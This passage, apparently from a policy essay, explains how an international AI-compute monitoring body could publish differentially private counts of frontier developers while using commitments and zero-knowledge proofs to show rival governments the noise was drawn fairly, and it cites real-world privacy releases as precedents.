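A government that distrusts noise could also demand exact figures after publication. Suppose the body has published a noisy total of 105.8 for one quarter, and a new majority on its board orders it to issue the exact total of 100 as a correction. A's nine rivals could then work out that A reported 40 units, although A had been promised noise. The Florida plaintiffs asked for this kind of reissue of the 2020 Census, and the Center for Renewing America has proposed one.

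The body's founding agreement could rule this out by permanently protecting every report under the rules in force when the developer submitted it. A later board could still change the method for future reports, as the Commerce Department did. Designing and testing a coarsened version in advance would also help, so that a dispute over noise would not stop publication for a year. The body would have to publish only one version for each quarter, because a rounded total beside a noisy one would give A's rivals more information about the same 40 units.

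## Issuing noisy figures that rival governments can check

Suppose the monitoring body announces that 11 developers have trained a model above some size, and adds that the figure contains random noise. A government that expected 8 can accuse the body's secretariat of choosing the noise to please a rival. The secretariat can't answer by revealing the number it added, because if the noise was +1, anyone could subtract 1 and learn the exact count. The American ban suggests that some governments would already distrust noise, and they could repeat the accusation every quarter.

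A publisher can blame a false figure on the noise, because the noise is secret. Biswas and Cormode (2022), in *Verifiable Differential Privacy*, call this secrecy a "perfect alibi". An earlier paper with the same title, by Narayan, Feldman and colleagues (2015), gives the example of a researcher who has 47 cancer patients in her database but wants to report 150. She can claim that the noise was +103, but at ε = 1 the chance of that is about one in 10⁴⁵, so anyone who knew the true count would catch her. Smaller lies are much safer because honest noise is often just as large. At ε = 1, an honest draw adds 2 or more to a count of developers 10% of the time. With the standard noise on the ten-developer total, the secretariat could publish 60 or 140 instead of 100, and more than a third of honest draws would be at least that far off.

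An ordinary audit doesn't solve the problem, because an auditor who sees the noise also learns the exact figure, so the developers would have to trust the auditor as well as the secretariat. Even then, seeing the noise would prove little, because the secretariat could have drawn it several times and kept the result it liked. If it drew the noise for the total twice and always kept the higher number, it would inflate the published total by 30 units on average, even though both draws were random.

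### Sealing the numbers before the draw

Cryptographers address this problem with verifiable differential privacy, which relies on two tools. A commitment is a scrambled string that its owner publishes to fix a number without revealing it. The owner can later reveal the number but cannot substitute a different one. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show others that a statement is true, for example that a committed number is either 0 or 1, without revealing anything else.

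Biswas and Cormode use commitments with a convenient property. Multiplying two of them gives a commitment to the sum of the two sealed numbers, so outsiders can add up numbers that they cannot see. Adapted to a monitoring body, their protocol for a count would work like this:

1. Each developer answers yes (1) or no (0). It publishes a commitment to its answer and gives the secretariat the answer and the key that opens the commitment.
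2. The secretariat picks a long row of secret bits, publishes a commitment to each one, and proves that each is 0 or 1.
3. The governments flip one public coin for every secret bit. Each government commits to a random number, then all of them reveal their numbers, and the sum decides whether the coin shows 0 or 1.
4. Wherever the coin shows 1, the secretariat switches its secret bit from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0.
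5. The secretariat adds the adjusted bits to the developers' answers and publishes the sum, with a key that combines all the individual keys.
6. Anyone can combine the public commitments, allowing for the switched bits, and check that the key opens the result to the published sum.

Suppose all ten developers answered yes and the secretariat used only four bits.

| | Bit 1 | Bit 2 | Bit 3 | Bit 4 |
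|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Public coin | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Adjusted bit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The four adjusted bits add up to 3, so the secretariat adds 3 to the true count of 10 and publishes 13. Four fair bits add up to 2 on average, so everyone subtracts 2 and gets a noisy count of 11. The governments know the coin flips but not the secret bits, so they cannot tell that the noise was +1.

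The secretariat can choose its secret bits however it likes, but it must seal them before it sees the coins, and combining any sealed bit with a fair coin gives a fair bit. The coins are fair as long as at least one government picks its number at random and keeps it secret until the reveal, so a government that trusts nobody else can guarantee a fair draw by doing this itself. Each developer can also confirm that the check in step 6 includes its own commitment, so the secretariat cannot drop or alter a report unnoticed.

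The number of commitments is public, however, so an eleventh commitment would reveal a secret eleventh project. To prevent this, each government could file a fixed number of commitments, say five, and fill the unused ones with zeros, which nobody could tell apart from real answers.

### What the proof costs in accuracy

The computing required is modest. Biswas and Cormode proved and checked a count over a million contributors in about 19 seconds, excluding network delays. The older system by Narayan and colleagues can handle more complicated queries. For a query over 63,488 records, 32 rented machines produced the proof in just under two hours for about $128. One machine could check the 20-kilobyte proof in about a second.

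Accuracy is a bigger problem for a table of ten. Coin flips don't produce the geometric noise that suits a single count, and they require a small δ, the allowance for the guarantee to fail. At ε = 1 and a δ of one in a million, Biswas and Cormode's formula gives about 1,450 coins, which add noise with a standard deviation of 19 to a count that cannot exceed ten. The formula is conservative, and a tighter calculation shows that about 80 coins are enough. Their noise has a standard deviation of 4.5, still more than three times the 1.4 of geometric noise.

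Sun and He (2025), in *VDDP*, remove most of this penalty by proving that the noise came from the whole-number version of the Laplace distribution, which is the geometric noise itself. In their tests, errors nearly matched those of ideal noise, and proofs were produced 50 to 4,000,000 times faster than with Biswas and Cormode's method. The gains were largest at small values of ε, where the older method can take more than half an hour.

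Their method does not yet work for whole-number Gaussian noise, and Gaussian noise is the usual choice for the weaker privacy guarantees that make the world total usable. Other researchers have proved that ordinary Gaussian noise was generated correctly, but their guarantee does not cover information that can leak through rounding in the computer. The monitoring body could avoid the problem by using Laplace noise for the total too. Laplace noise with a standard deviation of 10 units would hide a change of 10 units in any developer's figure at ε = 1.4.

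The developers could also generate the noise themselves. In *Distributed HDMM* (2025), each contributor adds a small random number to its own data, and these numbers add up to the right amount of noise in the total. This works well with thousands of contributors but badly with ten. For the total to have 10 units of noise, each of the ten developers would add about 3.2 units. A's nine rivals could then pool their reports and subtract their own compute and noise from the total, leaving A protected by only its own 3.2 units. For A to be protected by the full 10 units, every developer would have to add 10, which would raise the noise in the total to about 32.

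In *Robust, Lightweight Locally Differentially Private Histogram Estimation* (2026), each contributor randomises its own answer before anyone else sees it. The contributor seals the answer, receives random numbers from a server, and proves that it combined everything correctly. With ten developers at ε = 1, a count would have an error of about 3.0 under the standard method of this kind, compared with 1.4 when the secretariat adds the noise. The developers wouldn't need to trust the secretariat with their answers, but inspectors need the exact answers anyway.

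### What the proof assumes and leaves open

Biswas and Cormode proved that in any protocol of this kind, either a secretariat with unlimited computing power could fake a proof or a reader with unlimited computing power could break the secrecy. The commitments they use have the first weakness. Somebody who later solved the mathematical problem behind them could forge new proofs but could not read the old sealed reports. This suits a monitoring body, because a proof only has to be convincing when the figure comes out, whereas intelligence services may keep the sealed reports for decades.

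Sun and He assume a checker that follows the protocol but may try to learn what it can from the messages. In an AI agreement the checkers would be rival governments, so the designers would need a version that also withstands checkers who cheat.

Participants can also disrupt the draw by walking out. The secretariat knows the noise as soon as the coins are public, so if it could blame a technical fault and start over, it would again be able to choose between two draws. An agreement could forbid second draws, but a friendly government could cause the fault instead by refusing to reveal its number. If the rules then cancelled the figure, any hostile government could block publication in the same way. If they allowed a new draw without the government that walked out, a secretariat and one ally could redraw once. Allowing the new draw is probably the smaller risk, especially if a government that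 walks out loses its place in the draw for several years.

None of this shows that the developers told the truth. A commitment proves that the secretariat used the number that A reported, but if A trained with 40 units and reported 25, the proof would still pass. Inspectors would have to compare the reports with chip records and computing logs, though the commitment would help them by preventing A from changing its reported number later. Similarly, Narayan and colleagues point out that a proof shows only that a particular program produced the figure, and the program might not do what its author says. The governments would therefore need to agree in advance on the exact program and its definition of a training run.

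### What to print beside a figure

The body cannot print how far a figure is from the truth, since that would reveal the noise. It can print how the noise behaves, which readers need in order to judge the figure. The noisy count of 11 at ε = 1 might appear like this, as the third count in a series:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Figure | 11 developers have trained a model above the threshold |
| Noise | Whole-number Laplace noise: no error 46.2% of the time, an error of one 34.0%, of two 12.5%, of three 4.6%, of more 2.7% |
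| Range | 8 to 14, a range that contains the true count 97% of the time |
| Protected unit | One developer, including its subsidiaries |
| Privacy loss | 1 for this count, 3 for the three counts so far |
| Known limit | Ten developers have announced that they report |
| Proof | Where to find the commitments, the proof and a program that checks them |

The range comes from adding up the chances of small errors. The chance of an error of at most two is 92.7%, just short of the usual 95%, and allowing an error of three raises it to 97.3%. A noisy total would also need a range. With Laplace noise that has a standard deviation of 10, a published total of 105.8 would have a 95% range of about 85 to 127.

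A count of 11 looks impossible to a reader who knows of only ten developers, so that reader can shorten the range of plausible true counts to 8 to 10. If the reader thought every count from zero to ten equally likely beforehand, the chance that the true count is ten is now 63%. Another reader or a newspaper might take the 11 as evidence of a secret project, although one count at ε = 1 can justify raising a 10% suspicion to 23% at most. The entry should therefore include a note that properly drawn noise turns a true count of ten into 11 or more 27% of the time.

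Replacing a count of 11 with 10, because there are only ten known developers, or a negative count with zero would bias the counts, just as it would bias the regional totals. If no developer had a serious incident for five years, twenty quarterly counts with the negatives replaced by zero would add up to about 8.5 incidents on average. The body should publish the unaltered figure for analysts and put a plain reading next to it, such as "probably 8 to 10 of the ten known developers".

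Readers also need the running total of privacy loss, because the loss from a single release can be small even when the total is large. LinkedIn lets marketers query statistics about its users with an ε of 0.15 per query, but one marketer's queries can add up to 34.9 in a month. These numbers come from *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*, on Damien Desfontaines's blog. LinkedIn also gives the same noisy answer when a question is repeated on the same day, so that nobody can average the noise away.

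### Official releases that already carry an ε

The closest precedent from an international body is an artificial dataset on human trafficking, published in December 2022 by the International Organization for Migration (IOM), a UN agency with 175 member countries. IOM built it with Microsoft from case records on people the agency had helped. By IOM's count, the data cover over 17,000 victims in 123 countries and territories and their accounts of over 37,000 perpetrators. Desfontaines lists the release with an ε of 12, a δ of about six in a million, and one victim as the protected unit.

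| Release | Records | Protected unit | ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOM, trafficking victims and perpetrators (2022) | Over 17,000 victims | One victim | 12 |
| Israel's Ministry of Health, births in 2014 (2024) | 165,915 births | One birth | 9.98 |
| US Census Bureau, redistricting file (2021) | 331 million people | One person | 19.61 |

Most methods for making artificial data under differential privacy hide the real combinations of characteristics among invented ones. In the trafficking data that IOM and Microsoft released, an invented combination might have suggested a route that nobody had ever observed, and police might then have spent money on watching it. According to Microsoft, the team chose a method that limits how many combinations it invents, and published noisy counts beside the artificial records so that users could check one against the other. An AI monitoring body that published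 noisy incident counts would face the same risk of false alarms.

In 2024 IOM released a larger dataset with differential privacy. IOM says that it covers more than 206,000 trafficking victims from 190 countries and territories, and that several other organisations contributed records. *Towards synthetic data justice for development* (Ravn, 2025) uses IOM's datasets as a case study and warns of "synthetic-washing", in which faith in the safety of artificial data hides the unequal power between those who publish it and those it describes. The warning applies differently to an AI monitoring body, because its data would cover some of the richest companies in the world, which could defend themselves in ways that trafficking victims mostly cannot.

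*Differentially Private Release of Israel's National Registry of Live Births* (Hod and Canetti, 2024) reports that the officials who commissioned the data at first rejected artificial records, fearing that the public would see them as "fake" and as a government attempt to hide information. They accepted the records after the researchers added a test that each one resembled a real record. Hod and Canetti suspect that the test added little accuracy but made the release easier to trust. The ministry set its accuracy requirements in advance and published the data with a document describing suitable uses and with noisy measurements of the data's accuracy. A monitoring body could publish a similar document, but it wouldn't need the measurements, because it can calculate the likely size of the error in a single count from the noise formula.

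The body should not copy any value of ε from these releases. At ε = 12, the noise on a count of ten developers would be zero 99.999% of the time, so the body would in effect publish the exact count. The smallest of the three datasets has 1,700 times as many contributors as the ten-developer table, and its publishers spread their ε over many counts, so even a high total ε can leave a lot of noise in each one.

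Other publishers have used much smaller values of ε where the danger was greater. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, normally publishes statistics on its editors at ε = 2, but it used 0.1 for a one-off release about Russian editors. Values for business data have been larger. In the Census Bureau's demonstration tables for County Business Patterns, even a firm with four employees and a payroll of $100,000 had an ε of about 35.

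### Judging a claim of differential privacy

OpenDP, which runs a public registry of differentially private releases, says that few guidelines exist for choosing ε. *Differential Privacy Configurations Comparative Analysis* (2025) found that companies use a wider range of values than academic researchers do and disclose too little about them. The most detailed official guidance is NIST's final guidelines, which replaced the 2023 draft in March 2025. NIST gives the example of a software vendor who promises that nobody will ever be able to re-identify a person in a database. Differential privacy cannot support that promise at any useful ε, so a monitoring body should not make such a promise to developers.

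Near and colleagues arrange the things to check in a pyramid, with the value of ε and the protected unit at the top. These mean little if something underneath fails, such as the software or the security of the collected data. Published claims have gone wrong even on those two points. Google shared data on people's movements with an ε of 0.66, but the guarantee covered only one user's trips between two particular areas in one week, and the paper made this clear only after other researchers pointed it out. A paper on home energy data reported an ε of 0.843, but Desfontaines recalculated it with the correct formula and got 4.72.

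The software that adds the noise is harder to check than the formula behind it. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) describes a new testing tool that found bugs in major differential privacy libraries. *Revisiting Continuous Noise Sampling for Multi-Party Differential Privacy* (2026) examined methods that let several parties draw noise together, as rival governments would want to do, and found some insecure. The flaw grew worse as the noise increased. With Laplace noise at ε = 0.5 or less, where protection should be strong, an attacker could tell two datasets apart almost every time. The paper also presents a replacement that is proved secure.

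Governments could test the monitoring body's program by running it thousands of times on an invented table, such as the one with ten developers, and comparing the noise with the printed formula. That would catch many ordinary mistakes, but not deliberate sabotage. In 2026 Sun and He showed that someone could weaken a noise program in a way that no outside test can detect, and then learn far more than the stated ε allows. A state that supplied the body's software could use this to read its rivals' figures while everyone else saw normal noise. Sun and He recommend proofs like those described above as the defence. Developers therefore have as much reason to ask for these proofs as suspicious governments do.
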